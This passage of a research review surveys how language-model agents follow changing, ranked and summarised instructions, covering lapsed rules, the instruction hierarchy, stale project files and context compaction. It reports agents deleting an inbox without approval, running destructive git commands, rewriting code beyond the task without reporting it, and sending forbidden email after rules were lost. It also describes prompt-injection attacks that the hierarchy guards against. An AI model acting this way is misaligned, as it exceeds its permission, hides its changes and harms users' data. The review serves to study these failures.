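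Varshney and Yadav tested Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, in conversations of four to eight turns. It followed 79% of the rules in force and 11% of the lapsed rules that the researchers could check. Compliance with active rules fell from 88.7% at the first turn to 65.3% at the eighth, but compliance with lapsed rules stayed between about 9% and 13%. Zhu also found that the error appeared as soon as the user withdrew a rule and did not become more common afterwards. Following lapsed rules therefore doesn't seem to be a form of gradual forgetting.

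Newer and larger models can also act on content that the user has rejected. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested this with 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and tool calls. The user reveals each task over several messages. In one version, the user proposes a change partway through, such as buying two bags instead of four, and then rejects it. In another, the user accepts the change. A third version adds only clarifying questions. The table gives the share of correct final answers, with the figures for single models combined from Chen and colleagues' results by subject:

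| Model | No interruption | Clarification only | Change rejected | Change accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.1% | 54.1% | 58.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.0% | 60.9% | 53.9% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.8% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 44.0% |
| Average of eight models | 55.4% | 51.0% | 47.4% | 49.9% |

Rejected proposals lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, although they left the task unchanged. About half of this drop also occurs with clarification alone, so the rejected proposal itself accounts for perhaps 3.6 points. Claude Sonnet 5 did better after a rejected change than after harmless clarification.

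Chen and colleagues also examined tasks that models solved without the interruption but failed after a rejected proposal. The rejected content appeared in 59.6% of these wrong answers. When the user had accepted the change, the old requirement appeared in 31.0% of the corresponding errors. Each change concerned a detail of a single task, so the results are only indirect evidence about standing rules.

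### Replacing a rule at intervals

*SEQUOR* includes conversations in which the user replaces the current rule every five or ten turns. The user does this explicitly, for example by writing "Forget all constraints provided earlier" before giving the new rule. Accuracy recovers with each new rule but then often falls faster than it did after the first.

In the ten-turn version, accuracy averaged over 11 models was 22.7 points lower at turn 50 than at turn 1. Accuracy had recovered when the last rule arrived at turn 41, so most of that loss must have occurred within ten turns. With a single unchanging rule, a similar loss of 26 points built up over the whole conversation. Losses varied widely between models, from 7.5 points for Qwen3-235B to 45.5 for GPT-OSS 120B.

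The faster fall may occur because models imitate their earlier replies. By turn 41, the conversation contains 40 replies written under other rules. *SEQUOR* does not test this explanation.

Real users are rarely this clear. Someone who writes "actually, keep it casual" has not said whether an earlier word limit still applies, and the *SEQUOR* conversations do not include such cases.

### Entangled instructions

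When a user replaces all the instructions at once, the model also does not have to work out how old and new instructions interact. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (Han, 2025) introduced MultiTurnInstruct to test how well models handle such interactions. Earlier tests often did not require this. For example, on MT-Bench, a popular two-turn test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.94 out of 10 whether it saw the whole conversation or only the latest message.

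MultiTurnInstruct has about 1,100 conversations and nine tasks at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the model has to retrieve earlier instructions. At the middle level, it has to track changes, for example by picking a product from a list as the user's criteria change. The hardest tasks involve conflicts. In one, the model receives a stream of commands of different importance, such as settings for a room's temperature, and must carry out only those that do not clash with a more important one.

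Models remembered the instructions well. When asked to repeat an earlier instruction, GPT-4o averaged 0.82 on a measure of matching wording where 1 is perfect, and 61% of its answers scored 1. But GPT-4o's results on five of the nine tasks fell as conversations grew longer. This agrees with Kruthof's finding that models can restate rules they are breaking.

Models that tracked changes well also tended to do well at several other tasks, but this was much less true of the tasks involving conflicts. Resolving conflicts may therefore be a partly separate ability. Han tested models from the time of GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the scores themselves are out of date.

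### Training a model to track its rules

StateIF trains a model to keep track of rules in three steps:

1. **Simulation.** One LLM plays a user who changes the rules over 30 turns, another maintains the state machine, and a third answers the user. The answering model receives the status of each rule in plain sentences, such as a note that the user withdrew a request in turn 5. Yang keeps the best of five answers at each turn. After further filtering, 12,900 turns remain.
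2. **Fine-tuning.** The model being trained learns to begin its reasoning with a list of the rules and their statuses, which it must work out from the conversation alone. This puts the active rules close to the point where it writes its answer.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model tries several answers and receives a reward for each. Following active rules and listing statuses correctly raise the reward. Following lapsed rules, repeating itself and inventing rules lower it.

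Yang trained three sizes of Qwen3 and compared them with the original models on five public benchmarks, which give nine scores in total. The average gains in percentage points were:

| Scores | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 6.4 | 10.3 | 12.7 |
| Six from multi-turn tests | 6.5 | 11.1 | 14.7 |
| Three from single-turn tests | 6.1 | 8.7 | 8.6 |

The largest gain was on SysBench's strictest score, which counts only the correct turns before the first error in a session. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 50.4% to 75.3%.

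Yang attributes the larger multi-turn gains to better handling of changing instructions, but the evidence for this is weaker than the averages suggest. In the most striking result, Qwen3-32B lost 32.5 points over 30 turns of *SEQUOR* before training and only 3.0 afterwards. But that comparison uses the conversations in which the user gives three rules at the start and never changes them. It shows that the trained model retains rules much better, but it is little evidence of how the model handles changes. None of the nine scores measures residue separately either.

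StateIF also had mixed results against ImpRIF, which trains the same model, Qwen3-32B, on complex single instructions. StateIF scored 6.1 points higher on SysBench, but it also scored higher on both single-turn benchmarks, where no rules change. It scored 6.9 points lower on MultiChallenge, a multi-turn test without withdrawn rules.

Varshney and Yadav tested whether training a model to track rules makes it less likely to keep following withdrawn ones. At first, the training had the opposite effect. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B to list active and withdrawn rules, its list was exactly right in 92% of turns on familiar kinds of rule. But the share of withdrawn rules it still followed rose from 11.0% to 25.8%, because training it to obey rules had also made withdrawn rules harder to drop.

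They then trained the model on pairs of responses. In most pairs, one response followed a withdrawn rule and the other did not. This training cut the rate to 4.2% and hardly changed the accuracy of the list, but it also lowered the model's score on IFEval, the single-response test, from 72.5% to 66.0%.

StateIF's penalty for following lapsed rules might have a similar benefit, but Yang's published scores cannot confirm it.

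### Agents that use tools

All five benchmarks in Yang's evaluation grade text, and none tests an agent that uses tools. It is therefore unknown whether a StateIF model would ask for approval again at turn 11 if it could send email. An agent may also take many actions in one turn, so a list of statuses written at the start could be out of date before the turn ends.

*SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on five tasks, using seven models in two harnesses. Each agent received the same final requirements in five ways. One version stated them directly, while others repeated them, split them across messages, replaced an old requirement or cancelled a temporary one. The agent started work only after seeing every message.

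Average success was almost the same, at 78.8% for the direct version and 78.7% for the others. But in 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one of the other four. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents are sensitive to how requirements reach their final form. However, ordinary variation between runs could produce a similar figure. Even an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would fail at least one of four more runs in about a third of cases.

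In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested agents on requests that changed as they worked. Over seven turns, the user revealed details, revised them and switched tasks, but the request in the last turn always matched the original benchmark task. On 50 software tasks, GPT-5.5 fell from 86% to 80% (three tasks), Gemini 3.1 Pro from 86% to 84% (one task), and Kimi K2.6 from 86% to 72% (seven tasks).

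GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to zero, but mainly because it used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, most of them on file searches. Both studies tested changes to what the agent should build, but not to what it was allowed to do, such as an approval rule that lapses for one email and then applies again.

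## Rules from different sources and which one wins

In turn 12 of the email example, the agent should follow the company's ban over the user's request to copy in a consultant. The ban outranks the request, even though the request is newer. Developers train models to follow this kind of ranking, called an instruction hierarchy.

### Where the hierarchy came from

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) proposed ranking instructions by source as a defence against attacks. In one example, a user asks an email assistant to read the latest message, which contains an order to forward the whole inbox to the sender. A model that gives all text the same authority may obey. Wallace and colleagues compared such a model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

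One proposed ranking puts system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own earlier output, and tool output last. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, if the system message sets up a car-sales chatbot, the model should agree when a user asks it to speak Spanish, but not when a user asks it to sell a car for one dollar.

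They made different training examples for the two cases:

- **Compatible instructions:** An LLM split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts. The researchers placed the parts at different levels, and the model learned to respond as if it had received the whole request at once.
- **Conflicting instructions:** The model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse if it could not otherwise continue.

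Training GPT-3.5 Turbo this way made it much more resistant to attacks, but it also refused some harmless requests. The researchers assumed any instruction found while browsing or using a tool was conflicting. This assumption suits web pages better than software projects, where an agent may have to open a file to learn the team's rules.

### OpenAI's current order

OpenAI has since added a developer role. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's order of priority as system, developer, user and tool. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline.

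Guo and colleagues define the order as a procedure. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and goes through the roles from highest to lowest. Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

In the email example, the company's ban rules out any response that sends something outside the company. Copying in the consultant would do that, so the agent should disregard that request.

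The formula oversimplifies the behaviour it describes because it treats everything a role asks for as one set. The forbidden request would therefore also cancel the user's request for the reply itself. Guo and colleagues' explanation avoids this by dropping only the conflicting instruction. The formula also cannot represent a change of mind. If the user asks for summaries and later asks for none, no response satisfies both, so the formula would discard all of the user's instructions.

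### Training with conflicts that a program can check

IH-Challenge is a set of training tasks in which a program can check whether the model obeyed the higher-ranking instruction, such as to include the word "kiwi" or keep a PIN secret. A second model writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the first one fail, then tests and revises the message. The model being trained earns a reward when it still follows the higher-ranking instruction. Some tasks only look forbidden, for example because they mention a password that is not confidential, so a model can't succeed by refusing everything.

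Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 mini on these tasks. Its average score on 16 tests of resistance rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some individual scores were:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System and user conflict | 84% | 95% |
| Developer and user conflict | 83% | 95% |
| System and developer conflict | 86% | 86% |
| Share of chats preferred to o1's | 71% | 66% |

The training clearly helps models resist users who try to override the rules, but it slightly lowers general chat quality. It did not help with conflicts between the two highest roles. Many of the 16 tests involve deliberate attacks, so the average is weaker evidence about good-faith conflicts, such as when a user does not know about the company's ban.

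Other researchers have varied the training examples and the number of levels. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) creates preferred and rejected responses by running two conflicting text-processing instructions as Python programs. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and treats violations at the top as more serious than those at the bottom.

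### Tests with two conflicting instructions

Early tests found that most models had not learned the hierarchy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, gave 13 models the same tasks in three forms. All instructions came in one message, or they came from several sources that agreed, or a lower-ranking source contradicted a higher one. The average scores for four of the models were:

| Model | One message | Sources agree | Sources conflict |
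|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

Most of these models followed instructions from several sources nearly as well as instructions from one, unless the instructions conflicted. GPT-4o probably did best because OpenAI had trained it on the instruction hierarchy.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested simpler conflicts, such as a system prompt that asks for at least ten sentences and a user who asks for fewer than five. Six models from 2024 followed such rules 75% to 91% of the time when there was no conflict. When the two rules conflicted, the models followed the system prompt's rule in 9.6% (Qwen2.5 7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of responses.

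Geng and colleagues also put both rules in the user's message and found that all six models favoured lowercase over capitals and at least ten sentences over fewer than five. The models differed on word count. Qwen2.5 7B strongly favoured fewer than 50 words, while Llama 3.1 8B favoured at least 300. A system prompt will therefore seem more authoritative than it is when its rule matches the model's existing bias.

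Wording also affected the results, which it would not do if models followed the hierarchy. In IHEval's classification tasks, wording the higher-ranking instruction more strictly raised the average score from 25.9 to 47.0, while wording the lower-ranking instruction more strictly lowered it.

Both studies also tried telling models which instruction should win. IHEval added a general statement to the system prompt about which sources take priority, which brought no noticeable improvement. Geng and colleagues instead labelled the two conflicting rules and told the model which label took precedence. This raised compliance with the higher-ranking rule from 14.2% to 75.8% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 47.0% to 71.4% for GPT-4o. The tasks differ, but the results suggest that models apply a ranking of particular rules more reliably than a ranking of sources.

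All of these models are now old, and the scores are mainly useful as history.

### Up to twelve levels of priority

Two or three roles may be too few for an agent that takes instructions from a company, a department, a project, several skills and other agents. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) attach a priority number to each instruction and tell the model that the instruction with the lower number wins. Their benchmark has 853 tasks. In the coding half, each task has 12 style instructions, such as indenting with two spaces, four spaces or tabs. The other half adds conflicts to instructions from AgentIF.

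Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 13 models, at 42.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.2%. These scores make ranking instructions look harder than it is, because a model passes a task only if it follows every winning rule, about six in a coding task and 13 in the others. Many models would fail some of these tasks even if no rules conflicted.

A further experiment separated the two problems by holding the number of winning rules fixed while going from six levels without conflicts to twelve levels with up to 11 conflicts. Accuracy fell by 6.8 points for Qwen3.5 9B and by 24.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the other models in between. More conflicts therefore make the task harder, but by less than the headline scores suggest.

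GPT-5.4's coding score rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at high reasoning effort. The researchers also changed the priority numbers by up to three without changing their order, which should not affect results, yet five of six models switched between pass and fail on at least 8% of tasks. Ordinary variation between runs may account for some of these switches.

### Position, role and label

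Unlike a user's message, a system prompt comes first, carries the system role, and often reads like a policy. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of each instruction the same and varied how it reached the model. They tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families on tasks such as choosing where to write a file, and used programs to score all of the nearly 1.9 million replies.

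When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one. The range fell to 23% to 63% when the instructions were in separate messages. Benchmarks that put both instructions in one prompt may therefore give a misleading picture of how agents behave, since agents receive instructions over many messages.

The next comparison matters most for companies. It shows how often a policy at the start of the system prompt won against a later instruction from the user, a tool or a saved note:

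| Models | Share won by the policy |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (five sizes) | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 (seven sizes) | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% |

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system, developer and user messages, which probably explains much of its lead. These shares leave out replies that followed neither instruction, and including those replies lowers the gpt-oss figures to 35% and 51%.

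For tool calls and file writes, every model followed a policy sent at the start less often when it was a real system message than when it was a user message with a label naming the operator. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. This does not prove that the system role weakens a rule, because the chat formats also put the tool definitions next to the system text, which changes the policy's context. But operators of these models cannot assume that the system prompt is the safest place for a rule.

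The models also rarely told the user about the problem. A keyword search found that at most 2.9% of their replies mentioned a conflict or hedged. Most of the instructions were single synthetic lines, and the study did not include the leading closed models.

### Harness-IF: rules that go against a model's habits

Models often follow a rule because they would have behaved that way anyway. If a company requires a polite greeting in its emails, nearly every email will have one, but this is weak evidence that the agent read the rule.

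Harness-IF is designed to distinguish following a rule from behaving that way by default. Its 60 multi-turn coding tasks draw on a library of 642 rules. Each task places 25 to 35 rules on five surfaces, which are all the surfaces except the harness default. Huang and colleagues ran 12 models three times on every task and obtained verdicts on 256 different rules.

To find out what models do by default, they ran tasks without the rule on nine models. If at least five behaved in the same way, that became the default. This settled 287 of the library's rules, and the researchers used existing labels for the rest. Against-prior accuracy counts only the rules that oppose the default:

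against-prior accuracy = against-prior rules followed / against-prior rules judged

The results for six of the models were:

| Model | All rules | Against-prior rules | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% | 5.6 |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% | 5.9 |

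Accuracy across all rules ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%. Every model did worse on against-prior rules, which go against a model's usual behavior, by 5.8 points on average. Claude Opus 4.7 had a clear lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 across all rules but almost no lead on against-prior rules.

The 5.8-point gap understates the effect of habit, because the score for all rules includes the against-prior ones. Against-prior rules make up about 52% of the verdicts, so they score roughly 5.8 / 0.48 ≈ 12 points below the other rules. The judge in Harness-IF is unreliable, but the gap also appears in the verdicts that programs reached without the judge, where against-prior rules average 13.1 points below the score for all rules.

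Of the 8,440 failures, 77.1% broke rules that demand an action or set a minimum. It would be easy to conclude that agents tend to leave things undone. But the benchmark has far more rules of this kind:

| Type of rule | Times judged | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requires an action or sets a minimum | 27,306 | 23.8% |
| Forbids an action or sets a maximum | 8,443 | 20.8% |

The failure rates are close, so the 77.1% mostly reflects what people ask of coding agents. Still, a checker that looks only for forbidden actions would miss most failures.

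### Which surface wins in a coding agent

In the main Harness-IF tasks, models followed 83.1% of rules in tool descriptions and 73.6% of those in system prompts. These results cannot show which surface has the most authority because the surfaces held different rules.

Huang and colleagues therefore ran a separate conflict test. They placed two incompatible style rules on two surfaces, then swapped them in a fresh session, so that a model's preference for one rule would not favour either surface. Of 916 runs, 889 had a clear winner. The researchers ranked the surfaces for each model and also estimated a strength for each surface across all models:

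| Surface | Average rank (1 is highest) | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 2.22 | 0.57 |
| Project file | 2.22 | 0.65 |
| User instruction | 2.22 | 0.60 |
| Tool description | 3.78 | −0.53 |
| Skill description | 4.56 | −1.29 |

The strengths come from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives the chance that surface A beats surface B as

1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

A project file should therefore beat a tool description about 76% of the time and a skill description about 87% of the time. Being last in the prompt does not explain this ranking, because the user's instruction comes last but only ties for first.

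The test used nine older models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and just four pairs of rules. Only six of the nine showed the same order individually. There is fairly good evidence that skills and tools rank low on average, but this may not hold for a particular model or for rules about anything other than style.

An exact tie between the system prompt and the user is also surprising for models whose developers want the system prompt to win. An average can hide opposite tendencies, and OctoBench's conflict tests suggest that models do differ here. Ding and colleagues built 32 coding tasks, each with one contradiction between the system prompt, the user and a project file. An LLM judge decided which source the agent had followed:

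| Model | System prompt beats user | System prompt beats project file | User beats project file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.4% | 94.4% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.9% | 72.2% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.3% | 88.2% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 37.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 36.0% | 83.3% | 95.7% |

All eight models in the study usually gave the project file the lowest priority, whereas Harness-IF found a tie. The contents of the rules may explain the difference. In OctoBench's emoji conflict, for example, the system prompt always forbids emoji and the user always wants them, so the effect of the source's authority can't be separated from the model's own preference about emoji. McMillan's null result for a contradicting project file doesn't resolve the disagreement, because that study compared one file with another.

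The subject of the rule made a large difference. The next table shows how often the agent followed the system prompt when the user asked for the opposite. The last column concerns `git reset --hard`, a command that can destroy a programmer's work:

| Model | No emoji | Under 300 words | Never run the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 67% | 100% |
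| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 0% | 60% | 25% |
| ChatGLM-4.6 | 100% | 33% | 0% |

MiniMax-M2.1 ignored both style rules but always followed the rule about the command. ChatGLM-4.6 never used emoji but ran the command every time. In some runs, ChatGLM-4.6 first checked the project's state and suggested backups, which made it look careful. The percentages appear to come from only a handful of runs each.

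Six of the eight models never ran the command, which suggests that most models treat dangerous actions differently from matters of style. But the system prompt used much stronger language about the command than about length, and IHEval found that strict wording alone can change the outcome. OctoBench does not separate the effect of danger from the effect of wording. A model would probably follow the email company's ban on outside recipients more reliably than a rule about tone, but the company would need to test its own model before relying on that.

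### When the project file is out of date

A rule can also conflict with something other than an instruction, such as the existing code. For example, a project file may tell the agent to report messages with Python's `print` function when all the code has moved to logging. Outdated instruction files are common. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after the first commit.

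Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects with this kind of disagreement. The projects covered 16 conventions, such as how to store amounts of money, and each convention was used in both directions. For example, some files required `print` in a project that used logging, and others required logging in a project that used `print`. An agent then had to add a feature that involved four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's.

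The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on every project four times, twice with the project unchanged and twice with a sentence added to the user's own instruction file, for a total of 320 runs. The added sentence told the agent to follow the existing code when the code and documentation conflicted, and to report each inconsistency.

| Result | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex CLI, without | Codex CLI, with |
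|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that match the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that report the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrite existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Across both agents, adding the sentence raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Without it, 90.1% of choices followed the file. Claude Code almost always noticed that the file and the code disagreed and followed the file anyway. Codex CLI usually followed the file without comment, and in a quarter of runs it also changed the existing code to match it. The project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

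Xu and Wu explain this with the instruction hierarchy. Claude Code inserts the project file in a user message with an instruction to follow it exactly. The existing code arrives as tool output, which ranks lowest. They think the added sentence works because it is also an instruction and addresses exactly this kind of conflict.

The results fit that explanation but do not establish it. The existing code contains no instructions, so even someone who had never heard of the hierarchy might put a direct request ahead of a pattern in older work. Researchers could separate the explanations by delivering the project file's text as tool output and checking whether agents still follow it. Xu and Wu changed only whether the extra sentence was present, so their experiment does not test this.

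Claude Code also made exceptions for conventions about money and configuration, where it followed the file in fewer than half of its choices. Something other than the source of an instruction must therefore have mattered too.

### Whether following the file was a mistake

Xu and Wu designed the projects so that the file was out of date, but an agent cannot be sure of this. The file and the code would also disagree if a team had decided to move from logging to `print` but had not yet changed the old code. The file would then be the newer source, and new code should follow it.

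If the agent cannot ask, it is reasonable to follow an explicit instruction and report the conflict, at least for a convention that is easy to change later, because the user can then correct either the file or the new code. Claude Code did this in most cases. Where a wrong choice could cause real errors, as with money, the agent has more reason to match the code that already works.

Codex CLI's rewrites are harder to defend. The user had asked for one feature, but the median rewrite removed 198 lines across nine existing files. In at least 18 of the 20 cases, the agent's final reply did not mention the disagreement. A team in the middle of a migration might want the old code changed, but it would want to be told, and it would not want other parts of the program to break.

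The extra sentence gives the agent a general policy, not a way to recognise an outdated file. The policy happened to be right in all 40 projects, but in a project that was moving to a new convention, it would make the agent keep writing code in the old style. Xu and Wu did not test that case. Requiring the agent to report inconsistencies is useful in both situations, because it lets someone who knows the project's history know that there is a decision to make.

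## Rules lost when the conversation is summarised

In most of the tests so far, the rule was still in the prompt when the agent broke it. Compaction can remove the rule from the prompt, and the agent then continues without it.

### What happens at compaction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, describe the trigger as a simple comparison:

length of the history ≥ α × context limit

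According to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, α is usually between 0.90 and 0.95. With a limit of 200,000 tokens and α = 0.9, compaction starts at 180,000 tokens. The usual procedure is:

1. The harness asks a model, normally the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far.
2. It discards the old history. Some harnesses keep the latest messages word for word.
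3. It starts a new prompt with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, histories of about 100,000 tokens were on average 182 times as long as the summaries that replaced them.

Anthropic's default summary prompt calls for anything that would help the model continue, such as the current state and the next steps, but does not mention rules. Other prompts do, including the one in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, which calls for "constraints, or preferences that should persist". Salle and colleagues found that summaries written with the OpenCode prompt still left rules out. They suggest that the summarising model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and a rule is needed only to continue *correctly*. The email agent, for example, needs a record of which messages it has already read in order to resume, but it can work through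 the rest of the inbox without the rule that it must ask before sending.

### The OpenClaw inbox case

On 23 February 2026, Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that an agent had deleted the entire inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. TechBriefly (2026) put the loss at more than 200 emails. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal assistants. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting emails without approval, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

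Yue's own explanation is that compaction removed the instruction, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes it to her. She was not certain of the whole cause. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find beforehand but may have missed one.

Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could produce this behaviour. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and the same kind of request. The harness compacted the history once, at 100,000 tokens, using OpenClaw's summary prompt, which has a heading for constraints and preferences. They then continued each of 20 runs five times, with a different neutral message each time, such as "Keep going."

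| Stage | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule repeated in the next message | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. Two of those had a deletion (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%). The 100 sessions share 20 summaries, so they are weaker evidence than 100 separate runs. Still, the experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible. It also shows that restoring a rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In one of the 13 failures, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

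### The Governance Decay study

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the same effect across more models and rules. In each session, the agent receives a rule, does some harmless work, and then gets a request that it can't fulfil without breaking the rule. For example, the rule forbids email to outside addresses, and the request is to send a contract to an external lawyer. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, so the main result does not depend on an LLM judge.

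There were nine tasks and seven models. Chen ran each task three times per model under seven conditions, for 1,323 episodes in total. The table shows how often agents took the forbidden action in three of these conditions, with 27 episodes behind each model's figure:

| Model | Rule never given | Rule visible | Rule given, then one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
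| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Even agents that never received the rule (first column) took the forbidden action only 47% of the time, so the 30% in the last column is a large share of the violations that losing the rule could cause. DeepSeek and Kimi did worse after compaction than with no rule. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look normal, but DeepSeek had 16 violations after compaction and 10 with no rule, a difference that could be chance.

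Whether the rule survived in the summary predicted whether agents broke it. An LLM judge checked 405 compacted histories from five of the models. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where it had survived and in 38% of the 315 where it had not. Two-thirds of these histories came from conditions in which Chen had added text meant to crowd the rule out of the summary or have it removed. A smaller check, in which three judges voted on 81 compaction episodes, gave almost the same rates (0% and 40%).

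### Separating deletion from length

A conversation that needs compaction is also long, and agents can stop following rules in long conversations even when nothing has been deleted. Chen tried to separate the two causes with GLM-5.1:

- With the rule visible in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, the agent never broke it.
- With a summary that left the rule out, it broke the rule 60% of the time.
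- With the same summary and the rule put back, violations returned to zero.

The last two results are good evidence that deletion is enough to cause violations. The first is weaker evidence against length as a cause, because most harnesses compact only when the history is far longer than 5,900 tokens.

Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with histories of about 100,000 tokens. gpt-oss-120b responded freely or called tools in situations covered by six rules, such as never sending email on the user's behalf. Leaving out responses that the judge could not classify, it complied at these rates:

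| What the model received | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Full history, rule never given | 27.8% |
| Full history, rule included | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history that included the rule | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the rule added just before the request | 99.7% |

Summarising the conversation removed nearly all of the rule's effect. But the model also ignored the rule in about a quarter of cases when the full history still contained it, so summarising was not the only cause of failure at this length. A short summary with the rule restated at the end worked better than the full history, perhaps partly because the rule was closer to the request.

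Chen also asked whether the summarising model or the acting model was responsible, by having each of three models act on summaries written by all three. The figures are violation rates on the five company rules, with 15 episodes each:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |

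GLM-5.1 appeared unaffected in the main experiment, but it broke the rule in about half of the episodes when it worked from another model's summary, so its good record came from its own summaries. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent. The table supports the claim about the agent less well than the one about the summariser, since DeepSeek broke the rule 93% of the time when working from DeepSeek's summaries and Claude broke it 33% of the time.

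### Which rules are most at risk

In a further test with three models, Chen delivered the same company rules in four ways and measured the rise in violations after compaction:

| Where the rule was | Rise in violations |
|---|---|
| System message, which the harness preserved | 0 points |
| User's instruction | 50 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
| Tool output | 33 points |

The first result follows almost directly from the harness's design, because the harness did not compact the system message. It shows that a rule's survival can depend on where the rule is placed. In the email example, the company's ban on outside recipients would probably be safe because it is in the system prompt, but the user's approval rule could be lost because it is in an ordinary message.

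The content of the rule mattered as well. These are the rises for each of the nine tasks, averaged over all seven models:

| Rule | Type | Rise in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Write email only in English | Company rule | 67 points |
| Send no email outside the company | Company rule | 62 points |
| Use the approved channel for status reports | Company rule | 43 points |
| Spend no more than $100 | Company rule | 43 points |
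| Deploy only in one region | Company rule | 33 points |
| Do not delete production data | Safety norm | 14 points |
| Do not read a secret access key | Safety norm | 10 points |
| Do not disclose a social security number | Safety norm | 0 points |
| Do not turn off audit logging | Safety norm | 0 points |

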